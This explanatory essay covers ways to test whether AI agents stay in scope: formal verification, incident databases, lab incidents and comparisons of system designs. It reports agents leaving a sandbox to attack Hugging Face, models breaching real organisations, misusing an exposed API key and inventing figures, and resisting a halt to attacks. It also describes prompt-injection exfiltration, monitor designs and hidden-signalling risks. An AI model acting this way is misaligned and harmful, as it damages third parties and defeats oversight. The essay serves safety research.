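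On this scale, a benchmark is a level 2 verifier. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can run for a finite time and report how much it has not covered. Statistical certification, which uses random samples to bound a failure rate, lies between ordinary testing and proof.

"Guaranteed" is weaker than it sounds, because every guarantee is relative to the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system proven safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is 98 percent over 200 steps but only 37 percent over 10,000 steps.

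### A permission checker

The claim that an agent takes no action outside its scope needs only one line as a formal property. Let *P* be the set of permitted actions, and let *a*₁, *a*₂, … be the actions that the system executes. The property is:

for every *i*, *a*ᵢ ∈ *P*

In the payments job described earlier, the agent may edit files in the payments folder and run the test suite. The developer doesn't have to prove anything about the agent. A small program can stand between it and its tools:

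```
P = { edit any file in payments/, run the test suite }

on each request a:
    if a is in P:  execute a
    otherwise:     refuse a and log it
```

The proof is by induction. Before the first request, the system has executed nothing, so the property holds. For each request, the system then executes either nothing or one action that has just passed the membership test. The property therefore holds after any number of requests, regardless of what the agent requests or how capable it is.

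This holds only if the checker is the only route to the tools and the agent cannot change *P*. The file that the checker approves must also be the file that the system edits. This condition fails if a name inside the payments folder is a link to a file elsewhere.

Even when these conditions hold, the developer has proved something only about the checker, not the agent. The scope claim defined earlier is measured by attempts, so an agent that asks for customer passwords a hundred times and is refused each time violates it, even though the system as a whole keeps the property.

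Harm done through permitted actions is a bigger gap. The agent that deletes customer records from the payments folder to make a failing test pass executes only actions in *P*. Permitted actions can also cause harm in combination. An agent could edit a test file so that it sends the records to an outside server, and then run the test suite. The checker approves both requests because both are in *P*.

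A developer could close the second route by running the tests without network access. To rule out the deletion, they would need another property, such as "the number of customer records never falls", and a model of what each edit does to the records. They would have to measure how much useful work an agent can still do under tighter limits.

### Code, networks and idealised agents

A claim that someone has "verified" an AI system could refer to a proof about its code, the outputs of a neural network, or an idealised agent. These proofs differ greatly in what they cover and how large a system they can handle.

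A proof about code shows that a program does what its specification requires. The permission checker is a tiny example. A much larger one is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) that had about 8,700 lines of C when Klein and colleagues verified it in 2009. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a British research programme, describes a project in which DARPA, the US defence research agency, put seL4 and other verified components into real systems, including a manned helicopter. The components withstood sustained attack by expert testers.

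A proof about a neural network usually covers a bounded region of inputs. For an image classifier, it might show that changing every pixel by up to 1/255 of its range never changes the label. To do this, a verifier pushes whole ranges of values through the network. Take a toy network that computes

*y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 0.5)

and suppose the property is that *y* stays below 0.8 for every *x* from 0 to 1. The first term is between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so *y* is at most 1, which settles nothing. The verifier then splits the range. For *x* from 0 to 0.5, *y* is at most 0.5. For *x* from 0.5 to 0.75 it is at most 0.75, and the same limit holds from 0.75 to 1. These three pieces cover infinitely many inputs and prove the property.

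Splitting soon requires a lot of computation. Halving the range of every input once produces 32 pieces for a network with 5 inputs, but more than 10^900 for a network with 3,072 inputs, the number needed for a small colour image. Modern verifiers compute tighter limits and split more selectively, but network size still restricts what they can verify.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the problems on which thirteen such tools competed. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, whereas large language models have billions. It accounted for 18 of the 3,618 problems. Two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The researchers who supplied them kept them small because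 transformers are hard to verify, and these two labelled only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. All these figures are the sizes of the networks the tools were given, and a tool that ran out of time on a problem scored nothing for it.

A proof about an idealised agent concerns a mathematical description of a decision-maker. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, researchers model a human and an AI system as two players who share a reward that only the human knows. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, optimal play in this game includes active teaching, active learning and communication. The theorem assumes that there are only two players and that both play perfectly, so it does not cover a trained model that plays badly or pursues some other reward.

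One of the competition's problems is closer to a working agent. The task is to determine whether a neural network can keep a small drone stable, and the problem involves only 275 parameters. The drone's physics is also modeled by a small neural network, trained to imitate a drone that moves in two dimensions, so a proof of stability would apply to that model rather than to a real drone.

### What AI has made cheaper

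The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to extend proofs to larger systems. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024, set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA wanted this to yield guarantees like those people expect in nuclear power and passenger aviation. In November 2025 it dropped the machine-learning part of the programme. The programme's director explained in an interview that many of the capabilities this part would have funded now seemed likely to arrive soon anyway (ARIA, 2025).

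Ammann, who has since become director, set out the new plan in May 2026. The £18 million intended for machine learning now goes to tools that would let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs together. Ammann also thinks countries are now less likely to agree in time to run powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, so the programme, which ends in late 2027, concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

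Searching for proofs has become much easier. A proof checker can automatically determine whether a proof is valid, so developers can train a model by rewarding it for each proof that passes. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) reported that success rates on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26 to 63 percent in a year. Later in 2025, researchers used proof-checker rewards to train DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and an olympiad-level system described in *Nature*.

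AI has also made verifiers easier to write. A two-person team used Anthropic's Claude Code to write vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition, in two months. Second place is a test result, though, and doesn't prove that vibecheck is free of errors.

Verification of ordinary software has not kept pace with its production. Ammann cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The toolkit has nearly twice as much code as seL4 had in 2009, and the rewrite came without a proof. Proof effort has historically scaled badly with system size, and Ammann's programme is a bet that AI can change this.

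Deciding what to prove also still takes work. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust in the results to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to read. An AI system could write the induction proof for the permission checker with almost no human effort, but the developer would still have to notice that permission to both edit and run the tests allows nearly anything.

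### What the critics dispute

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough to extend them to it. One of his examples is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it can't produce a dangerous virus. He thinks predicting the harm from a new virus would require simulating an entire human body. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

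Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that only places a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is enough to prove that the temperature never reaches 60. For the virus, it would be enough to refuse to make it if any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, although this rule would also block some useful gene therapies. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the original proposal, wants a biosafety board to list the allowed sequences, so that the proof can leave out the biology and only has to show that the machine makes nothing else. This works like the permission checker, and the board still has to answer the hard question of which sequences are safe to make.

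A formal specification can set a limit on the probability of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe makes this point in reply to Dickson. Critics sometimes miss it and think advocates are promising that nothing will ever fail.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that cautious models of this kind could be both sound and informative. A model broad enough to be certainly true of human behaviour may allow so many outcomes that no action can be shown to be safe. He thought Ammann's plan to monitor the system for signs that the world no longer matches the model was an excellent idea, but argued that monitoring would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That argument is weak, because the guarantee only ever applied if the model was accurate, and monitoring checks whether it is. His main objection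 is much harder to answer without a working example, which he said he would love to see. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn formally analysable models and points to earlier work on measuring such a model's error, but it is a research agenda rather than a working example.

The specification may be an even greater obstacle than the model. Dalrymple and colleagues point to theoretical proposals for defining harm, but acknowledge the difficulty of formally specifying that a chatbot never gives "harmful" advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Measurable proxies for harm tend to stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against them. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system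 should do, and that theirs at least lets outsiders see and dispute that statement.

Ammann often proposes verifying a property that is easier to check than safety itself. In one design, a capable but untrusted controller runs a machine while a simple, cautious one stands by. The verifier looks a couple of steps ahead and checks only whether the cautious controller could still bring the machine back to safety. If it couldn't, the cautious controller takes over before those steps happen. This suits power grids and supply chains. Ammann concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, which is a major limitation because developers' safety frameworks are mostly about general-purpose language models.

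Critics also point out that the networks in use are far too large to verify. Omohundro agrees that directly verifying systems like transformers is unlikely to be practical. He would instead leave the network unverified and require it to supply a proof with each solution. A gatekeeper would check the proof, which takes little computation, before the solution could affect anything. A solution that passes could still carry a hidden message, so Ammann would also require a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The network could then signal only through its choice to give that solution or decline.

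This approach deals with the size of the network by restricting the tasks. One commenter on Ammann's post asked what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify if developers had to prove both correctness and uniqueness. Ammann hopes that many narrow applications will add up to broad coverage, but nobody has estimated that fraction. When an agent repairs software, the quality of the specification limits how well a gatekeeper can check the repair.

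### A property without a proof

Most agent developers are far from being able to prove that their agents satisfy a formal property, but the property is still useful because it defines in advance what counts as a violation. In the verification competition, each specification describes a counterexample, an input in the allowed region whose output breaks the rule. A tool that reports a violation must provide the input, and Ladner and colleagues check it by running the network. If tools disagree, the burden of proof is on the one that reports a violation.

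Even so, the organisers had to tighten the rules. Because computers round numbers, earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that narrowly missed the conditions. In principle, one tool could correctly prove that no violation existed while another got credit for finding one. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its result can't count against tools that reached the opposite answer.

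A developer can do the same for the 3,000-run test of the scope claim by writing *P* into a file before the first run. A program can then mark every logged action, including attempted ones, as inside or outside *P*, and anyone who disputes the count can point to a line in the log. As in the competition, borderline cases need a ruling beforehand, such as whether a link inside the payments folder counts as part of the folder.

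*P* captures only the literal definition of scope, so the developer still needs a separate criterion based on intent. But critics can read *P* before the test, see that it lets an agent delete customer records, and object while the developer can still change it.

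## The case for incident records

Critics who read a list of permitted actions before a test will find only the gaps they think of. Incident records reveal some of the others. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user had asked it not to send Slack messages. The agent took the request to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Hardly anyone would have thought to test for that misreading, but a test is easy to write now that it has happened.

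Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that such "unknown unknowns" appear only when models are exposed to the full range of real use, however thorough the laboratory testing. Her method uses reasoning models to find misbehaviour from users' responses to it. It will miss anything users don't notice, but it can find failures nobody predicted.

A single case can also refute the claim that an agent never acts outside its scope, which no number of clean runs can prove. If the case comes from real use, the developer can't dismiss it as an artefact of testing.

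But the incident has to be documented well enough to establish what the task was, what scope the agent had, and what it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says this requires activity logs, details of the system and information about its tools, none of which the public databases hold. A refutation is also narrow, because if the developer retrains the model or weakens the claim, the old incident will provide little evidence about the new claim.

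### What the databases hold

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database. Its founders took inspiration from the programme that gives every known software vulnerability a standard identifier, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Members of the public submit reports, and human editors group them into incidents. The database held just over 750 incidents in 2024 and 1,200 by October 2025. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* has now classified 1,600 incidents.

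The AI Incident Database covers a wide range of "harms or near harms". One recent entry concerns a transcription tool that put a false claim of drug use into a patient's medical record. Another concerns a Kansas police lieutenant who used a licence-plate reader system to monitor his estranged wife. The second entry is based on a news report from October 2022 that was added to the database in September 2026. Plotting incidents by the date they were added would therefore place this one about four years late.

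Seven submitters also supplied more than 70 percent of the incidents, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). If two of them stopped submitting, the number of recorded incidents could fall without any change in AI systems.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitors AI incidents and hazards to give policymakers what it calls an evidence base. It uses software to gather cases from news coverage. An incident is an event in which an AI system led to harm, for instance to health, property, human rights or critical infrastructure, and a hazard is one in which it plausibly could have. A new register combines the OECD's records with the AI Incident Database and five other collections. Heute's *Wenn KI versagt* counts 25,824 records in the register but warns that several may describe the same event.

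The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database and doesn't collect its own cases. The model records the type of risk, whether a human or an AI system caused the incident, whether the cause was intentional, and whether the incident happened before or after deployment. It also rates severity from Negligible to Catastrophic in each of 13 categories of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* explains that the scale leaves out harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a large number of Negligible ratings doesn't mean that many people suffered slight harm.

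It is unclear how far these labels can be trusted. One of the tracker's pages says that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study. Another page from the MIT AI Risk Initiative says that the model's labels match expert consensus about as closely as two experts' labels match each other, and that an article on this will follow.

Matching the level of agreement among experts may be a weak standard. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) measured how well coders agreed on whether an incident matched a monitoring question, using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On injuries involving autonomous vehicles, pairs of humans averaged 0.56, while pairs of a language model and a human averaged 0.69. The study had only three to six human pairs per topic, too few to show that the model does as well as a person. Still, the human average of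 0.56 on a question as concrete as vehicle injuries suggests that people would disagree more about whether an agent exceeded its scope.

### Why a count is not a rate

The number of reports is the product of how much people use a system, how often it fails, and what share of failures somebody reports. In these invented figures, reports double in every row after the first:

| What changed | Runs | Failures per 10,000 runs | Share reported | Reports |
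|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10 million | 1 | 10% | 100 |
| Use doubled | 20 million | 1 | 10% | 200 |
| Reporting improved | 10 million | 1 | 20% | 200 |
| Systems got worse | 10 million | 2 | 10% | 200 |
| Systems got safer, use quadrupled | 40 million | 0.5 | 10% | 200 |

Someone who sees only the last column can't tell these rows apart, even though the systems in the last row are twice as safe as they were.

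The UK-based Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which counts posts on X in which users describe AI systems scheming or behaving in related ways. The count nearly doubled between June and July 2026, to more than 300, according to Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, which relays a report in The Guardian. The attack on Hugging Face made the news in July, which may have made people more likely to post about odd behaviour, and more people may have been using agents. The increase is a reason to investigate, but we can't conclude from it that agents became twice as likely to misbehave.

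Percentages can also mislead. The MIT tracker shows that lack of capability or robustness accounted for a falling share of incidents between 2021 and 2025, but the number of such failures could still have risen if fraud and deepfakes grew faster. For example, an increase from 50 of 100 incidents to 80 of 400 would reduce their share from 50 to 20 percent.

Incident records are even less reliable for comparing companies, since a company that publishes its failures will look worse than one that hides them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures, gets its largest block of records from a single independent research site. It states that none of its counts estimates how common failures are or how risky a vendor is. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

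Aviation can calculate accident rates because airlines and regulators know how many flights take off and how many hours they last. If accidents and flights both double, the rate hasn't changed. Developers of self-driving cars can count miles in the same way, but *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) puts the requirement for severe outcomes at hundreds of millions of miles. That fits the arithmetic used earlier for clean tests. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show that its rate is lower.

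For AI agents, the equivalent of a flight hour would be a run or an action. Developers would have to break the total down by model version, type of task, permissions and network access, because an agent without network access can't attack a website. For the claim about scope, the most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which the agent met an obstacle it could have got round by leaving its scope. Developers would also have to record the runs in which a safeguard held, which people seldom report, according to the registry's makers.

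*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a model to estimate what incident records leave out. The model divides incident counts by a proxy for AI use, corrects for reporting delays, and uses Google search trends to adjust for surges in public attention. This is better than using raw counts, but a rise in harm may also cause searches to surge, and the correction would then hide part of that rise.

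The newsletter *Profitable Panic* makes the same point against press coverage of the 2026 incidents. It compares them to plane crashes, which are news because they are rare, and complains that nobody reports how often AI systems work normally. This objection is correct against claims about frequency, but a single incident can still disprove a universal claim.

### Three laboratory incidents as tests of the claim

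In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate agents from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI, METR and the safety research organisation Redwood Research investigated. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

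This refutes the scope claim for those agents on either definition of scope, since attacking another company wasn't on a list of permitted actions and nobody wanted it. OpenAI had relied on the sandbox. Diario TI's article *OpenAI* reports that the company's monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't active in these evaluations. The safeguards lacked a criterion requiring that monitoring be active before any evaluation starts and that an alert reach a person within a stated time of an agent's first contact with the internet. According to Știrile ProTV, employees had also noticed signs of uncontrolled behaviour weeks earlier. A rule stating which signs call for a pause would have required somebody to act on them or explain why not.

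The message board also undermines the 3,000-run test's assumption that runs are independent, because agents that talk to one another can all go wrong together. An evaluator would have to prevent them from communicating or count the whole group as one run.

The Medicare case shows a gap in how incident scope is defined, because two accounts differ on what an OpenAI agent accessed. According to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced in September that the agent had hacked Australia's national healthcare database. *Profitable Panic* describes only access to non-public files on the Medicare Statistics portal, a government website for data on the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI has been reviewing what its models did during training and evaluation, and expects the work to take months.

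A person who asks an agent to "find these statistics online" has no authority to let it read a government's unpublished files, even if the instruction seems to cover any file the agent can reach. So far, the definition has set the scope by that person's permission alone. It must also require that the owner of any outside system has permitted the action. The case also shows that there should be a deadline for telling the owner. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian government, according to *Profitable Panic*, and Albanese said this was "way too long".

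On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The breaches happened because the evaluations depended on the models' attacks staying inside the exercise, and the test environments didn't ensure this.

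Whether the agents left their scope depends on their instructions. If the instructions permitted attacks on anything within reach, a literal scoring program would find no violation, even though the agents had breached three organisations. The missing criterion is a check of the test itself. Before each evaluation, someone other than its designer should confirm that the environment can't reach outside systems, and the evaluation should not start if it can.

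Another criterion would cover what an agent does once it learns that its targets are real. In a separate UK AI Security Institute test, Mythos 5 was "very difficult to shift" from an attack even after hearing that it was dealing with real developers, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

### Turning an incident into a test

Turning an incident into a criterion takes four steps: reconstruct the case, identify the assumption that failed, write a regression test (which checks whether an old fault has come back), and look for the same failure elsewhere. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) summarises a case to which these steps apply, one of six incidents that OpenAI published in September 2026. A model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county found an exposed API key, which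 works like a password for software, and used it without authorisation. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made some up.

To reconstruct an incident, investigators need logs of what the user asked for, what the model had permission to do, and what it tried first. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes work in which language models infer possible causes from incident reports and arrange them in fault trees. These causes remain hypotheses until somebody checks them against the logs.

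The failed assumption was probably that a simple factual question gives an agent no reason to use someone else's password. Testers who assumed this might well have run their password tests only on agents doing system maintenance.

A regression test could ask ordinary factual questions whose answers are unavailable, with a harmless decoy key within reach. The model fails the run if it tries to use the key. Invented figures would need a separate criterion, because a model could stop using keys but still invent figures. The developer should first run the test on the model that caused the incident. If that model always passes, the test hasn't reproduced the failure. The developer can then run the test on later models, requiring enough runs without a failure to support the chosen failure rate. Some questions should stay secret, because publishing the incident increases the risk of contamination.

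Looking for a fault elsewhere means varying the task, the type of credential and the model. The best argument for publishing incidents is that other companies can then look for the same fault in their own models before it causes an incident. OpenAI gives this as a reason for its disclosures.

The best-documented example of the whole route tests OpenAI's safeguards rather than its models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) described tests of the company's monitoring system on recorded incidents. OpenAI replayed the agents' activity from the Hugging Face attack with its current monitors switched on. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the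 agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

The replay turns "our monitoring would catch this" into a testable claim with a time, and later versions of the monitors can fail that test. But OpenAI expanded the monitoring system in response to the attack, so detecting it in the replay is close to the minimum one could expect. The replay also can't show how an attacker would react to being monitored. Diario TI reports that no independent party has published a validation of the result.

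An incident in September is better evidence because OpenAI didn't choose it. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is one success, and the number of escapes the monitors missed is unknown.

OpenAI can partly estimate what its classifiers miss. These lightweight classifiers screen the traffic first, and a random 5 percent of what they pass as harmless still goes to a stronger reviewer. If the reviewer found two real problems in that sample, the estimate would be roughly 40 in all the traffic the classifiers had passed. That estimate would leave out any problems the reviewer also missed.

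OpenAI has also changed how it tests models. Evaluations for GPT-6.2 check whether agents attack infrastructure outside their authorised task or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI also has "auditor" agents vary tasks and environments to find new failures, and it turns some of the results into fixed tests. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and trying to cross sandbox boundaries. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and tests containment by having its strongest models try to break out.

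### What developers have to report

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of a model or loss of control over it if this causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such deception and materially raises catastrophic risk.

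The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A draft of the accompanying Code of Practice asked for the chain of events and an analysis of root causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* presents such reporting as a way to get the kind of evidence public databases lack.

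As TIME points out, both laws require developers to report only the most serious incidents. An agent that tries to leave its scope and fails will usually fall below the threshold, although such near misses can warn a developer before any harm occurs. Even the Medicare access might not have to be reported, since no public account mentions a death, an injury or a disrupted service. Under both laws, the report goes to a public authority rather than to the owner of the system that the agent entered. Neither law requires developers to report how many runs took place without trouble, so even with perfect compliance, the reports wouldn't be enough to calculate an incident rate.

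Below those thresholds, publication is up to the developer. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, any employee can flag a case for publication under OpenAI's new framework, but technical staff decide whether to publish it. OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms and to findings that challenge assumptions about safety. That is a sensible way to choose cases to learn from, but repeat occurrences of a familiar failure may never be published, even if that failure is becoming more common.

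## The case for comparing system designs

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped relying on sandboxing alone and expanded its monitoring. Developers often respond to an incident this way, changing the system around the model and calling the new version safer. Incident records can't establish that the new version is safer, because they don't show how the old version would have handled the same work.

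A comparative architecture study tests how the design around a model affects safety and usefulness. Researchers hold the model, tasks and computing budget fixed, vary the design, and measure both outcomes together in each version, or arm, of the experiment. If nothing else differs, any difference in results beyond chance must come from the design. A badly written task also distorts the comparison less than it would distort a single benchmark score, because it usually affects every arm.

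The main argument for these studies is that many safety proposals are claims that one design is safer than another, and a comparison tests that claim directly. It also measures how much work the agent can still do, which a proof about a permission checker leaves out.

### CaMeL on AgentDojo

An agent that reads email may open a message with instructions to forward the user's files to a stranger. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads while doing its job. If the agent follows them, it violates the scope claim, because the user never permitted that action.

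Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a defence called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (March 2025). If a user asks an agent to send a colleague a summary of some meeting notes, a "privileged" model receives the request but not the notes, and writes a short program to fetch the notes, have them summarised and send the result. A "quarantined" model with no tools reads the notes and writes the summary. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can check security policies before each tool call. A malicious line in the notes can spoil the summary but can't add a step to the program.

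AgentDojo, the usual test for such defences, has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software, and 35 goals that an attacker tries to make the agent carry out. Researchers report the share of attacks that succeed and the share of users' tasks that the agent completes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original evaluation as showing much better security than prompt-based defences, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness.

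They then ran their own comparison, in which a coordinating agent delegates AgentDojo's tasks to specialist agents. Across five models, with 949 attacked cases for each, an average of 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with it. The benefit depended heavily on the model. For GPT-4.1, attack success fell from 36.1 to 0.5 percent. For GPT-5.5, no attack succeeded with or without CaMeL, although stronger attacks might have revealed a difference. On AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL cut task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

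Every attack that still succeeded used a gap between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction hidden in the database passed with the summary into the notification agent's instructions, and that agent also emailed the data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by passing untrusted text between agents through a separate channel. No attacks then succeeded, but the score on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points.

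Other reruns found a much larger downside to using CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) each introduce a new design and compare it with CaMeL. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests ten defences on a harder benchmark.

| Rerun | Tasks | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | All of AgentDojo | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 | The new design completed 59 of 97 |
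| Garby and colleagues | AgentDojo's banking tasks, with security policies on | None | 18 of 48 runs | With policies off, CaMeL completed about twice as many, but some attacks succeeded |
| Li and colleagues | 60 open-ended tasks | None | None | Undefended GPT-4o completed 53 percent, and 38 percent of attacks succeeded |

CaMeL's design explains the last row. It writes its program before it reads any data, so it performs poorly when the data should change the plan, for example when a checkout page asks the customer to log in first. All the tasks in AgentDyn require this kind of replanning, while Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do. A system that completes no tasks can still resist every attack, so attack resistance alone does not show that a design is useful.

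CaMeL's benchmark results also depend on the mix of attacks. Garby and colleagues point out that in 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needs tool calls that would never appear in a program written for that task. Separating the plan from the data is generally enough to stop these attacks, so a benchmark with more of them will make CaMeL look better. The evidence supports using CaMeL for work that can be planned in advance, but gives little reason to use it for open-ended work.

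### How errors spread among agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five designs using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The study tested 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, with the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. The six benchmarks covered web browsing, finance, a planning game, office work, software repair and command-line tasks.

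In the independent design, several agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without checking them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator hands out subtasks and checks the results. In the decentralised design, agents debate one another. The hybrid design has both an orchestrator and direct contact between agents.

| Design | Average task success | Error amplification in the logs |
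|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that independent agents failed 17 times as many tasks. Kim and colleagues also compared failure rates, and each team's was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. When they tried to predict success from all their measures of coordination, error amplification had no significant effect of its own.

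The best design also changed with the task. Centralised teams did 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research different questions in parallel, but 50 percent worse on the planning game, where each step depended on the last.

Task errors are only a proxy for safety, since an agent that uses somebody else's password to get the right figure still succeeds at its task. To learn which design best keeps agents within their scope, researchers would have to count out-of-scope actions in the same logs. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes a more direct way to measure how errors spread, by planting a marked error in the first agent's instructions and recording what share of the other agents adopt it. A tester could instead plant a suggestion to use a decoy password and count how many agents try it.

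### Agents compared with bare models

Developers often test a model's refusals by sending it requests directly, then sell the model as part of an agent. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, both directly and through five harnesses. A harness is the software that turns a model into a scientific agent. Adding one could increase harmful compliance even when the request was made openly. Adaptive attacks, which adjust to the system's responses, mostly failed against the bare models but were highly successful once a harness was added.

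A much larger study found little effect from two of its three designs. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same test items directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. One scaffold let the model reason and use simple tools in a loop, and another added a critic that reviewed the first answer. Each lowered measured safety by 0.8 percentage points, a statistically significant drop. Gringras had decided beforehand to treat differences within 2 points as equivalent, so both designs counted as about as safe as using the model directly.

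The third scaffold split each question among several workers and lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. Much of this drop may be an artefact of the answer format, because the split removed the multiple-choice options from most workers' prompts, and Gringras found that changing the format alone could move scores by about 5 to 20 points. The scaffold also had opposite effects on different models. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse with this scaffold and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better.

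These findings are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues because Gringras tested mostly multiple-choice questions without an attacker, while Lee and colleagues tested requests for dangerous help, some under deliberate attack. A developer who claims that an agent is as safe as its underlying model needs to test the agent on the risk in question.

Scientist AI, a prominent proposal, would remove agency from part of the system. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates the likely consequences of actions without pursuing goals of its own (*AI Safety*, 2026). If an ordinary agent proposed installing a software patch, the Predictor could estimate the risk first. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls the idea an architectural "safety bet". It doesn't yet seem to have been compared experimentally with an agentic design.

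In such an experiment, researchers could give the same agent either a Predictor or an ordinary language model as its supervisor, then count the harmful patches each supervisor lets through and the good ones it blocks. They couldn't use the same model for both supervisors, because Scientist AI requires its own kind of training, but they could match the two on computing power and forecasting skill.

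### Choosing between safety and usefulness

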